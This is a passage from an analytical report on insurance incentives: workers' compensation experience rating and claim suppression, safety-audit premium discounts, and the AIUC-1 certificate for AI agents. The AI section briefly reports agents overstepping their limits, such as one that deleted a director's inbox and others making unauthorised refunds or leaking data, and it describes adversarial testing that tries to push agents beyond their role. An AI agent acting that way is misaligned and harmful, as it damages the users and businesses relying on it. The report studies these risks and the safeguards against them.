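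Firm size could explain some of this. Rating factors rose with the size of a firm's premium, and Tompa and colleagues do not list firm size among the other variables in the presentation. A large manufacturer can usually find desk work for an injured welder, while a five-person workshop may have none.

In 2004 Ontario raised the rating factors from a range of 25–90% to 40–100%. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues examined this change in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (2013), using the records of 21,558 firms. Every type of claim they list became less common, including permanent impairments and sudden injuries. But claims were already falling (the researchers write that the changes "follow secular trends"), so the decline is not good evidence of prevention. The increase also applied to every firm, which left no unaffected group to show what would have happened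 without it.

A later study by Tompa and others compared about 13,000 organisations in Ontario with 6,600 in British Columbia over five years. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that larger premium adjustments were associated with fewer claims in both provinces. The reductions were larger and quicker in Ontario, where one good year could earn a large rebate, but lasted longer in British Columbia, where premiums changed gradually over several years. Tompa thought British Columbia's approach might make employers less tempted to manage claims aggressively in the short term, but might also discourage expensive safety improvements that take years to pay back.

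The time an employer has to earn a rebate probably affects how it responds. An employer that wants a rebate by December can persuade an injured worker to return to work on Monday, but may not be able to replace a dangerous machine in time to benefit.

### Workers who do not claim and employers who stop them

Many injured workers never file a claim. This under-claiming often has nothing to do with the employer, whereas claim suppression requires some action by the employer or its agent. The distinction matters because a worker who doesn't know about the insurance would not claim under any system of premiums.

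Employers can suppress claims in several ways. They can threaten a worker or wrongly say that the injury isn't covered. They can also keep paying the worker's wages if the worker doesn't file a claim, which may feel like a kindness. Other employers report the injury but say that the worker lost no time, or press the worker to drop a claim already under way. If an employer pays a team a bonus for an accident-free month, coworkers may pressure an injured colleague not to report, without the employer saying anything.

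The Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims* describes a review of 100 files in which Ontario's workers' compensation board had charged employers. In 48 of them, there were signs that the employer had directly tried to prevent a claim, with overt threats in nine cases and subtler methods in the other 39. The files confirm that suppression happens, but they can't show how common it is because they include only employers the board had charged.

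Surveys of injured workers are a better source. For *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression* (2020), Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady ran an online survey of 699 people in British Columbia who said they had suffered a work injury or illness in the past three years. They recruited 349 at random from a survey company's panel, then added 251 people with less formal education and 99 who answered in Cantonese, Mandarin or Punjabi. Of those who lost at least two days of work, 53.7% did not claim workers' compensation.

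The most common reasons for not claiming were not knowing about the benefits or how to apply, at 40.1%, and thinking that a claim wasn't worth the time, at 35.9%. Only 14.3% mentioned pressure, including pressure from colleagues. Saunders and colleagues estimate that between 3.7% and 13.0% of all respondents experienced suppression, with the lower end more likely. The 3.7% is 26 people who lost at least two days and didn't apply because they feared trouble or their employer pressured them. They make up about 12% of those who lost that much time and didn't claim. The 13.0% includes everyone whose employer asked them not to report lost time or threatened them over it, even if they claimed anyway. About a third of those who reported suppression said the same employer had also helped them file the report.

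Other Canadian surveys produced a wide range of estimates:

| Survey | Eligible injured workers who did not claim for lost time |
|---|---|
| Shannon and Lowe, 2002, national | 40.0% |
| Manitoba, 2013, 200 workers by telephone | 40.2% |
| British Columbia, 2019–20, 699 workers online | 53.7% |
| Nadalin and Smith, 2020, three provinces | 64.5% |

The Manitoba and British Columbia figures count only workers who lost two or more days of work. In all four surveys, the researchers relied on people's memories and could not confirm that each injury qualified for benefits. In Manitoba, 11.5% of respondents had experienced overt suppression or knew of a colleague who had.

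Reports of these findings sometimes confuse the two problems. The Tyee (2022) quotes a review that extrapolated from the British Columbia survey to estimate that about 45,000 injuries in the province went unreported in 2019, and described this as "a significant level of claim suppression". Judging by their own explanations, most of the workers who did not report injuries did not know how to claim or did not think it worthwhile.

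Even so, suppression could easily be large enough to explain the results of the experience-rating studies. In the British Columbia survey, 46.3% of workers who lost two or more days filed a claim. If injuries stayed the same but that share fell to 42.6%, claims would fall by 8%, and fewer than four in every hundred of these injured workers would have to stop claiming. The surveys can't show whether this happened, because they measured claiming at one time and did not compare employers with strong and weak financial incentives.

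### Serious injuries and minor ones

An employer can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than an amputation. If claims fall because workplaces are safer, serious injuries should usually become rarer too. If only minor claims fall, some minor injuries have probably gone unreported.

In British Columbia, minor claims fell while long-term disability claims rose. In Ontario, firms with higher rating factors did not have significantly fewer permanent impairments. Neither result gives much evidence that experience rating prevented serious injuries. It might still have prevented some minor accidents in both provinces, because measures such as dry floors and better gloves prevent more cuts and falls than deaths.

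The results from California look better. Zhang and colleagues argue that claims with time off work are harder to suppress, and these fell by 11%, compared with 8% for all claims. However, an employer can turn a lost-time claim into one without lost time by keeping the worker on the payroll or assigning light duties. Such reclassification would make lost-time claims fall more than all claims, as they did, but it would not reduce the total. The 8% fall therefore means that either there were fewer injuries or some never became claims.

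### Claims and outside records

Researchers can use hospital records and worker surveys to count injuries even when no one files a claim, just as they could use fire-brigade call-outs to count fires at the warehouses. They could then compare the fall in claims with the fall in injuries.

None of the Californian or Canadian studies of experience rating made this comparison. They all measured safety by claims, which employers had a financial reason to reduce. An older US study, *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, used injury rates for 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. It found that higher benefits increased the injury rate less in larger firms, whose premiums depend more on their own record. But large firms may also be safer for other reasons, so Campolieti and colleagues consider size a weak substitute for a direct measure of experience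 rating.

### The number of claims and their cost

If employers hide mostly cheap claims, the average cost of the remaining claims should rise. For example, an employer group with 80 claims of $1,000 and 20 of $16,000 has an average claim of $4,000. If ten of the small claims go unreported, the average rises to about $4,330. If better safety instead prevents a tenth of each kind, the average stays at $4,000.

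Neuhauser and colleagues found that the average cost of a claim did not change in their Californian data, and they concluded that experience rating had made workplaces safer rather than reduced reporting. This is the best single piece of evidence for prevention, though it would be stronger if the presentation gave a margin of error. The average could also have stayed the same if employers concealed low-cost injuries, which would raise it, and brought workers with expensive injuries back sooner, which would lower it.

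In British Columbia, the average cost of a medical-only claim rose by about $41, a large increase on an average of $83. That would happen if the cheapest claims had disappeared. The changes in average cost for other types of claim were not statistically significant.

The average cost of a claim can also rise for reasons unrelated to reporting. Claims Journal's *Claim Counts Down, Losses up for California Workers' Comp Private Self-Insureds* (2025) covers employers that pay for injuries themselves instead of buying insurance. These employers reported 7.4% fewer claims in 2024 than in 2023, while their average cost per claim rose for the second year in a row. Unreported injuries could explain those figures, but so could more expensive medical care or the prevention of minor accidents.

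In Ontario, days on benefits fell by a larger percentage than the number of lost-time claims, so the average lost-time claim was about 2% shorter for every tenth added to the rating factor. If firms had only hidden short absences, the average would have increased. Workers were returning to work sooner, but the records can't show whether they had recovered, had suitable light work or felt they had no choice.

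Research on the return to work has the same problem. A researcher named Smith told OHS Canada, a trade magazine, that an employer's premium rate influences whether a worker is back the day after an injury, but added, "We don't know why." He suggested that employers might be either adapting the work or suppressing claims. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick-Listed Workers?* tested the first possibility with a Dutch reform. It estimated that experience rating raised the share of temporary staff on sick leave who had adapted work by about 6 percentage points, from around 30%, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect.

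### How much of the fall is prevention?

Some of the drop in claims probably reflects fewer injuries. The Californian results come from large groups of employers with comparison groups, and the effect of a surcharge grew over three years, as one would expect if employers needed time to change their equipment and training. Total claims fell, not only those with lost time, and Neuhauser and colleagues found no increase in average cost. A higher modifier plausibly prevents a few per cent of injuries, with a larger effect in construction. However, Zhang and colleagues say they did not extensively explore claim suppression, so their 8% is better treated as an upper estimate of injuries prevented.

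The strongest evidence that employers respond by managing claims comes from Ontario. Firms there with higher rating factors had more denied claims and more permanent impairments with no time off, which more rigorous inspection of machinery can't explain. The 2012 study also found more claims that reopened after they could no longer affect the employer's premium, according to the Institute for Work & Health. An employer can save money in all these ways without making the workplace safer. But some claims management is good for workers. Somebody with a back injury may recover faster on light duties than at home, and an employer that arranges them reduces the harm even though it did not prevent the accident.

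The difference between California and Ontario may come partly from their formulas. Ontario's rebates depended on the full difference in costs and arrived soon after the injury, so employers benefited quickly from shortening a claim. In California the premium changes later, and once a claim exceeds the threshold, its length no longer affects the premium. Employers there then have one less reason to rush a worker back, but they still have a strong reason to avoid a claim in the first place.

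### Making small injuries cheaper to report

Insurers can reduce the incentive to hide injuries by changing which costs count toward the modifier. California leaves out the first $250 of every claim. WCIRB's *The first $250 of every claim is excluded* says that this removes any reason under experience rating to hide "first aid" injuries. But for an employer with a threshold of $10,000, a $2,000 claim still counts as $1,750. Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-17-855* excludes the first $3,670 of each claim without disability benefits. An employer there can report a $2,000 hospital visit without raising its modifier, as long as the worker doesn't receive disability benefits.

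That condition creates another incentive. Washington also gives employers a discount for having no claims that involve such benefits, and according to a question on Washington L&I's website, the agency "encourages firms to keep injured workers on salary" to avoid losing the discount. The worker still gets paid and the medical claim still exists, so this isn't necessarily suppression, but a fall in Washington's lost-time claims could reflect a change in who paid the wages rather than a drop in injuries.

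Another approach is to get injury reports from someone whose premium doesn't depend on them. Newfoundland and Labrador pays for prompt medical reports, so the board often hears about an injury from the doctor before the worker files a claim. The Institute for Work & Health says this is thought to discourage employers from suppressing claims.

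## Premium discounts for passing a workplace safety audit

Under experience rating, an employer loses money when a worker claims for an injury, which gives it a reason to hide injuries. A discount for a certified safety programme adds no such reason, because the employer usually keeps it however many injuries it reports. The danger is that an employer can write a safety manual, collect the discount and change nothing on the shop floor. Researchers have used injury claims to evaluate three such discounts in Canada and the United States.

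### The Certificate of Recognition

The Certificate of Recognition began in Alberta in the mid-1990s. British Columbia introduced it for construction firms in 2003 and extended it to all industries in 2006. To earn the certificate, an employer sets up a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. The employer must then score at least 80% in an audit.

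In British Columbia, certified employers get a 10% rebate on their base premium. *Evaluating OHS prevention programs* (McLeod, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, they could get another 10% for a separate certificate in managing injuries and returning people to work. Alberta refunds up to 20% of the premium, but only to certified employers that bring their claim costs below a target. Its refund therefore partly rewards having few claims, which gives employers the same temptation to suppress them.

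Larger employers in Alberta have to hire an outside auditor, and an industry safety association reviews the auditor's report. The certificate lasts three years, and the employer audits itself in the two years between outside audits. Employers with ten or fewer workers can assess themselves from the start, but the association still reviews their assessments.

### What the auditor has to see

British Columbia's audit has eight parts, each worth 10% to 15% of the marks. *The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (McLeod, 2019) lists how auditors verify each part. They read documents and interview people for all eight, but must observe the workplace for only four: management commitment, hazard control, inspections and accident investigation. They don't have to observe it for written work procedures, training, programme administration or the joint health and safety committee. For training,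 an auditor can read the attendance records and ask a forklift driver what the course covered without watching the driver operate the forklift.

The parts of the audit that don't involve observation are worth at most 60% of the marks, so a firm cannot reach 80% on those alone. But documents and interviews also count towards the other parts, so a firm with excellent records could lose some marks for what the auditor sees and still pass.

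An audit also describes the workplace at only one point in time. A factory probably looks much the same all year, but a building site changes every week. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, suggest this difference as one reason certification in Alberta had its largest effect in manufacturing, where lost-time injuries fell by 25% compared with similar firms.

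### Injuries at certified firms

The first large study in British Columbia compared 5,106 certified firms with 205,000 others from 2005 to 2012. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries than those* (2016) reports that certified firms had 12% to 17% fewer serious injuries, after adjusting for differences that existed before certification. A later study matched 5,224 certified firms with 4,334 others of similar size and industry. ConstructConnect, a construction news site, reports that this study, which covered 2003 to 2016, found a 12% fall in claims for disability or death and an 11% fall in serious injuries.

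Neither study found clearly fewer claims for medical care alone at certified firms. The province's experience rating showed the opposite pattern. Because minor injuries are easier to hide, a drop confined to serious ones is unlikely to be mainly a reporting effect. McLeod attributes it to certified firms being better at controlling the hazards that cause serious injuries. Some injured workers who would once have stayed at home may also have moved to light duties, which would add to the medical-only claims and hide a drop in minor injuries.

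The Alberta study suggests that such a shift does happen. It compared 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones, matched on industry, size, premium rate and year. It also counted injuries that led to modified duties without time off. Compared with the matched firms, injury rates at certified firms changed as follows after certification:

| Type of injury claim | 2001–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 |
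|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | −12% | −12% | −21% |
| Modified duties, no lost time | +47% | +28% | −2% |
| Both types together | +4% | −2% | −13% |

In the first ten years, certified firms had fewer injured workers at home and more on light duties, with no clear fall in total injuries. Over the whole period, lost-time injuries fell by 14% but total injuries fell by only 3%, and changes of 4% or less could be due to chance. Counting only lost-time claims would have greatly overstated the number of injuries prevented.

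The figures for 2011 to 2015 are much better evidence of prevention, because lost-time injuries fell without a rise in modified duties. Firms in their first three years of certification also had 13% fewer injuries of the two types combined in that period, so the improvement was not limited to long-certified firms, which might have stayed in the programme because they were good at safety.

These figures all come from accepted claims. McLeod and colleagues point out that under-reporting would exaggerate the benefit only if firms under-reported more once they were certified. Alberta's refund gives certified firms a reason to under-report more.

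### Were certified firms already safer?

Before certification, Alberta's certified firms were not safer on average than the matched firms. Their lost-time injury rate was about the same, and their rate for both types together was 8% higher. But the average hides a large difference between firms that hired an outside auditor and small employers that assessed themselves. The study's regression results for lost-time injuries in two industries show this clearly:

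| Industry and type of audit | Certified firms' injury rate before certification, compared with matched firms | Further change after certification |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, regular audit | −5% (not significant) | −10% |
| Construction, small-employer audit | −19% | +1% (not significant) |
| Transport, regular audit | +14% (not significant) | −19% |
| Transport, small-employer audit | −32% | −10% (not significant) |

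Small employers that joined were already safer, and certification made no clear difference to their injury rates, which is close to a pure sorting effect. Small manufacturers were an exception, as their injury rates fell by 24% after certification, though the estimate is imprecise. Larger firms had ordinary injury rates before they joined and improved afterwards, which looks more like prevention.

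Even for larger firms, the improvement may have another cause. A company might hire a new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also replaces the worst machines, but who would have replaced them anyway. Firms may also apply after an unusually bad year, when their injury rate would probably have fallen without certification. The study did not match firms on past injury rates, so it cannot rule this out. McLeod and colleagues accept that certification may have been a marker for other changes at the firm.

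Results for single industries also deserve some caution. The first British Columbia study found large reductions in construction and only small ones in manufacturing. In the later, matched study, manufacturing was among the industries with the greatest effect, and construction showed an effect only after 2009.

### Do higher scores mean fewer injuries?

Among certified Alberta firms, those that scored 80% to 84% had 29% more lost-time injuries than those that scored 100%. For regular audits alone, the difference was 43%. Small employers' scores were unrelated to their injuries, and almost half of their audits resulted in full marks.

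In British Columbia, McLeod used construction association audits with 14 parts to see which scores best predicted injuries. For seven of those parts, the lowest-scoring firms compared with higher-scoring ones as follows:

| Part of the audit | Share of marks | Difference in serious injuries | Difference in short-term disability claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations and reporting | 9% | +53% | +51% |
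| Hazard assessment and control | 13% | +28% | +49% |
| Training and communication | 14% | +19% | +41% |
| Joint health and safety committee | 6% | +33% | −6% |
| Company safety policy | 8% | +14% | +4% |
| Protective equipment | 6% | −10% | +13% |
| Safe work practices | 5% | +4% | −7% |

Investigating accidents and dealing with hazards predicted injuries far better than having a company policy, as one would expect if policies are easy to write and every firm has one. The smaller differences may be noise, since the presentation gives no margins of error. For investigations, causation could also run partly the other way, because a firm with many accidents has more investigations for an auditor to criticise.

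Among construction firms, scores from external audits were consistently related to injuries, while scores from internal audits had a much weaker relationship. Insurers should therefore put little weight on scores that firms give themselves.

A British Columbia firm gets the same 10% discount whether it scores 80% or 100%. Scores above 80% may help predict injuries partly because a firm gains little by inflating them. If moving from 85% to 100% earned another 5% off the premium, more firms would coach their staff for the interviews, and the score would probably predict injuries less well. This weakens the case for a board to offer larger discounts for higher scores, even if the injury figures seem to justify them.

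### Pennsylvania's safety committees

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given employers 5% off their premiums for having a safety committee of managers and workers. The state's Department of Labor & Industry certifies the committees. Each must have operated for six full months before certification, according to the department's *Certified Safety Committee Information*, and the employer must train its members.

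In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010) used injury claims from 1998 to 2005 to compare participating firms with matched firms that had been about as likely to join. Injury rates did not fall more among participants than among the matched firms. McLeod and colleagues, who used a similar method in Alberta, say the participants' rates rose relative to those of other firms.

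Larger firms, firms in dangerous industries and firms with high injury rates were more likely to take part and less likely to drop out. This may be partly because a percentage discount is worth most to employers with high premiums. The average participant's premium is $94,500 before the discount, so a 5% discount saves the firm about $4,700 a year. The average eligible employer has a premium of $11,100 and would save about $560, which may not cover the cost of the time its staff would spend in meetings.

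Liu and colleagues also used state audits of some participants from 1999 to 2007. Many firms with certified committees were not meeting the requirements, including the requirement to train committee members. Firms that trained them had fewer injuries afterwards, and injury rates fell more at firms with good compliance than at firms with poor compliance. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) inferred that the programme probably prevents injuries but that too few firms carried it out to affect the total.

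Training committee members may prevent injuries, but firms that follow the rules are probably better run in other ways that could also prevent them. There is stronger evidence that many employers complied only on paper, collecting discounts for state-certified committees without the activity that certification was supposed to guarantee.

Newer figures suggest that the discount still doesn't match participants' claims. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers policies from 2006 to 2022. Participants received an average discount of 5%, but insurers would have had to add a 2% surcharge to match participants' loss ratio to that of other employers. At the average participant's premium, the difference between the discount and the surcharge is about $6,600 a year.

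This does not prove that the committees prevent nothing. The bureau's starting premium already includes each employer's experience modifier. If a committee prevents injuries, the modifier should fall and lower the premium before the insurer applies the 5%, so the employer would get a reward twice for the same improvement. The figures do suggest that the certificate gives an insurer no reason to expect lower losses than the modifier already predicts. (The bureau adds that participants should not necessarily have paid more, because insurers also adjust prices in ways it did not examine.)

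### Washington's drug-free workplaces

In 1996 Washington State began offering private employers a 5% premium discount for up to three years if they adopted a drug-free workplace programme. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report* lists the requirements: drug and alcohol education, supervisor training, an employee assistance programme, and tests for job applicants and for workers involved in injuries. The bill left the rules for certifying and decertifying employers to the Department of Social and Health Services. An inspector could verify most of these requirements from contracts, training records and test results, without observing how anyone works.

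Wickizer, Kopjar and colleagues (2004) compared 261 companies that enrolled in the second half of 1996 with about 20,500 that did not, using claims from 1994 to 2000. Injury rates fell significantly more at enrolled companies in construction, manufacturing and services. Injuries that caused four or more days off work also fell significantly in construction and services, but not in manufacturing. The evidence was strongest for construction, where there were small net savings.

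Drug testing workers after an injury complicates these results because it can discourage them from reporting injuries. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Analysis HB 2346* (2000) describes the tests as applying when the circumstances of the injury were within the worker's control. A roofer who smoked cannabis at the weekend and cuts his hand on Monday may treat the cut himself to avoid a test, even if his employer does nothing to discourage reporting. The company's recorded injury rate then falls.

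*Employee assistance programs, drug testing, and workplace injury* found that drug testing was associated with fewer minor injuries but had no significant relationship with injuries that caused lost work. Under-reporting would produce this pattern. In Washington, the fall in longer absences makes prevention more plausible in construction and services, but under-reporting could explain the whole result in manufacturing.

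Testing applicants may also shift injuries between employers. If people who use drugs avoid the enrolled companies and find work elsewhere, the enrolled companies become safer, but their competitors may become more dangerous. Comparing the two groups would make this shift look like a success for the programme.

### The discount, the audit and the safety programme

The three evaluations each measured a package that combined a discount, some form of certification and a set of safety practices. None changed one part while keeping the others the same, so they cannot show that the discount reduced injuries, even where injuries really fell.

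Many firms in Alberta may have sought certification for reasons other than the refund. Certified firms employed 47% of the province's workforce in 2016, but major companies in industries such as construction and oil require contractors to be certified before they can bid, so a contractor might seek certification even without a refund. McLeod and colleagues recommend studying how different kinds of rebate affect participation and injuries.

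Evidence about the audit comes mainly from comparing outside audits with self-assessment. Outside audits were associated with larger falls in injuries and produced more informative scores. But the Alberta employers that assess themselves are also small, and a roofing firm with six workers has less time and expertise to run a safety system than a larger firm, however carefully someone audits it. The Pennsylvania results on training are the most direct evidence about safety practices, because firms there received the same discount whether or not they followed the rules.

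The rebate's value for money depends on how much of the improvement certification caused. In British Columbia, claims for disability or death account for nearly all compensation costs. If certification caused the full 12% fall in those claims, and their average cost stayed the same, the savings would roughly cover a 10% rebate. If a third of the fall would have happened anyway, certification saved only about 8%, less than the board pays in rebates. Certified employers with fewer claims can also get a lower premium through experience rating, which can bring discounts of up to 50% over time, according to WorkSafeBC's *How to reduce your premiums*.

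A board could isolate the effect of outside audits by sending auditors to a random half of the small employers that now assess themselves, while keeping the discount and safety requirements the same. It could test the discount by offering a larger rebate to randomly chosen uncertified firms, then comparing injuries at all the firms offered the larger rebate with injuries at all those offered the usual one.

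## AIUC-1, an insurance-linked certificate for AI agents

British Columbia gives employers a rebate for passing a safety audit. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, applies a similar idea to AI agents. A company whose agent passes tests and an audit becomes eligible for insurance against the agent's mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, launched the standard in 2025.

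### What an agent can do wrong

Trout and colleagues define an AI agent roughly as a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out and then acts, with little or no human supervision. An online furniture shop might use one to answer customers, look up their orders and pay refunds without human approval. If the program only drafted replies for a clerk to send, the clerk could catch its mistakes.

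The shop might want insurance against two kinds of loss. A first-party loss falls on the shop itself, such as when the agent deletes its order records. A liability loss falls on someone else, who then sues the shop. For example, the agent might promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, or give one customer's address to another. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

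Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, which would make a claim hard to settle. Ordinary business policies may cover some losses caused by AI agents, but insurers have begun to exclude them, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes.

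### Requirements, tests and audits

According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements break down into 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and 65 depend on what the agent does. Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices that holds the certificate and helps shape the requirements for voice agents.

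Some of the evidence a company has to produce is paperwork, such as a plan for responding to failures or a record of checks on suppliers. Some is technical, and Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says auditors must review the agent's code, configuration and logs. The rest comes from tests in which an assessor tries to make the agent misbehave.

The mix varies between groups. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society groups, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements. The society group covers the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks or cause a catastrophe, so the requirements that address the greatest possible harm may be the easiest to meet with documents alone.

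Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, and the company fixes them. AIUC then tests the live system with thousands of simulated attempts to make it fail. Finally, an auditor examines all the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit is yearly.

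That is frequent compared with workplace safety, where an outside auditor visits a large Alberta employer once every three years. But software can change overnight. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment whenever a bank makes a material change to an agent's model, instructions or tools. If the furniture shop switches to a new model the day after a quarterly test and nobody reassesses the agent, it could run untested for almost three months. Neither Limebear nor Zeltser says whether a failed retest suspends the certificate.

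### Following one rule to the certificate

Requirement D001 concerns invented answers, or hallucinations. One of its controls calls for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", according to Prediction Guard, a company that sells such validation. Groundedness validation automatically compares the agent's answer with a trusted source before anybody acts on it. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the agent drafts a message promising 90, the check should block the message.

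The shop satisfies this control by showing the auditor its code or settings, which establish that the check exists but not how well it works. Prediction Guard itself describes the check as probabilistic, so it will miss some invented answers.

A second requirement, D002, addresses this by making the shop appoint outside experts to test for invented answers at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of the requirement, the experts' report must include the types of error they looked for, their method and findings, and the shop's progress in fixing problems, with deadlines. The shop must also keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence.

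Suppose the experts ask 400 questions and the agent invents 12 answers, a rate of 3%. The shop improves the check, and in a second test the agent invents four, or 1%. If the agent answers 20,000 similar questions a month, the improved check prevents about 400 invented answers a month and leaves about 200.

The copied text of D002 sets no maximum, so it doesn't establish whether 1% is good enough. AIUC probably has some rule for deciding, since co-founder Rune Kvist described a score that leads to a pass-fail certificate, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). But without a published pass mark, an outsider cannot tell whether the shop passed easily or narrowly, or whether it would have passed at 3%.

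A reasonable argument against a single pass mark is that a 1% error rate may be tolerable for questions about sofas but unacceptable for questions about medicines. In AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board, the test report records the criteria for that agent, and the bank decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This flexibility makes sense for a bank that reads the whole report, but an insurer that sees only a certificate would not know which criteria the agent had met.

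The reliability group likewise pairs rules with tests for agents that use tools, meaning other software they can act through. AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund.

| Risk | What the company shows | What an outside assessor tries |
|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | D001: code or settings for checking answers against a source | D002: tests for invented answers, every quarter |
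| Unauthorised actions | D003: permitted tools, limits on transactions and records of what the agent did | D004: attempts to make the agent act without permission, open restricted data or exceed its role |

Human approval of sensitive actions is optional under D003, so a shop could meet the requirement while letting the agent pay refunds without it, as long as the other limits worked.

### ISO 42001 and the NIST framework

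Two better-known frameworks mainly cover how an organisation manages AI. ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning policies, reviews by senior managers and documentation. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How a particular agent behaves, and its safeguards | How the organisation manages AI | How to manage AI risks |
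| Certificate | Yes, from AIUC | Yes, from accredited certification bodies | No |
| Repeat checks | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Review every year in a three-year cycle | None |
| Maximum failure rate | None in the copied text of D002 | None | None |

ISO 42001 sets no performance threshold, so the furniture shop could in principle hold that certificate while its agent invented one answer in ten. AIUC-1 requires someone to measure how often this happens, which gives an insurer much more information, but a requirement to test an agent doesn't by itself require the agent to do well.

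Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates, because a well-tested agent can deteriorate if the company deploying it is badly run, and good management doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried to break the agent.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy linked to AIUC-1. Its agents speak to customers by phone or online, for example to arrange appointments or answer complaints. They had undergone 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust, but did not say how many they had failed.

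The policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving incorrect information. TBPN Digest, summarising an interview with Kvist, lists financial losses from invented answers, data leaks and unauthorised advice. Buyers choose cover for the three to five risks that worry them most.

The announcement attributed the cover to unnamed "leading insurers" and did not state the premium, limit, deductible or exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* had earlier reported the company's claim that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less. The amount matters because AIUC presents the insurers' willingness to offer cover as a sign of their confidence in the certificate. An insurer that risks $50 million on an agent shows more confidence than one that risks $100,000 for a high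 premium.

It is also unclear which agents the insurance covers. ElevenLabs says that businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform, each with its own instructions, information and tools. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. The same reasoning applies to testing a platform, because an agent that gives sound answers about property listings might give bad ones about loans, even with the same voice and safeguards.

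Customers can certify their own agents, and ElevenLabs says its built-in safeguards meet up to 75% of the requirements. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineers' time setting up the tests. This may have been quick because the platform had already done the difficult work, or because the certificate requires little of a customer beyond what ElevenLabs supplies. It is unclear from the announcement whether a customer needs its own certificate to get cover.

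Other companies have since entered the market. In October, Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reported on a new company. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, says it covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes another product, which is backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market and has AI coverage limits of $25 million or more per organisation.

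None of these reports includes claims data, and as of December 2026 no claims figures for agents with AIUC-1 certificates appear to be public. Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether certified agents lead to fewer claims than other agents, much less whether certification made them safer or they were already safer when they applied.

### Does the certificate lower the premium?

An AIUC-1 certificate is not known to lower premiums. When AIUC launched, Insurance Journal reported the company's claim that the cost and availability of cover would depend on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Neither report gave a figure. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, wrote that the price of trusting an agent "now has a number on it", but the article quotes no premium; its main number is the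 $40 million that AIUC had raised from investors.

The certificate affects whether a company can get this kind of cover. Kvist says insurers offer the cover to companies that earn the certificate. If they offer it to nobody else, there is no premium for an uncertified agent, and so no discount to measure. Underwriters told Woods that many technical controls likewise affect whether a company can get cyber insurance.

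Refusing cover can be a stronger incentive than a discount, but only until the agent reaches the pass mark. Suppose the shop could pay $30,000 to reduce its false answers from 1% to 0.2%. If the agent passes at 1% and insurers charge the same rate for every certified agent, the shop saves nothing on its insurance by improving. Insurers could avoid this by using the test score behind the certificate. TBPN Digest says that they do use the score in the policies, but not how much it changes the premium. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores as one factor in setting prices. How well that works depends on what the scores can predict.

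Li wrote in 2026 that the industry had not settled how to price or underwrite losses from agents. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data. So an early policy could be cheap because AIUC and its partners want customers and data, whether or not the certified agent is safe.

Outsiders may have trouble finding the prices. Romanosky and colleagues could study cyber insurance because many US insurers file their rates with state regulators. AIUC's insurance runs through Lloyd's, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's co-founders. Lloyd's insurers generally sell in a part of the US market where they don't have to file rates.

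### One company in several roles

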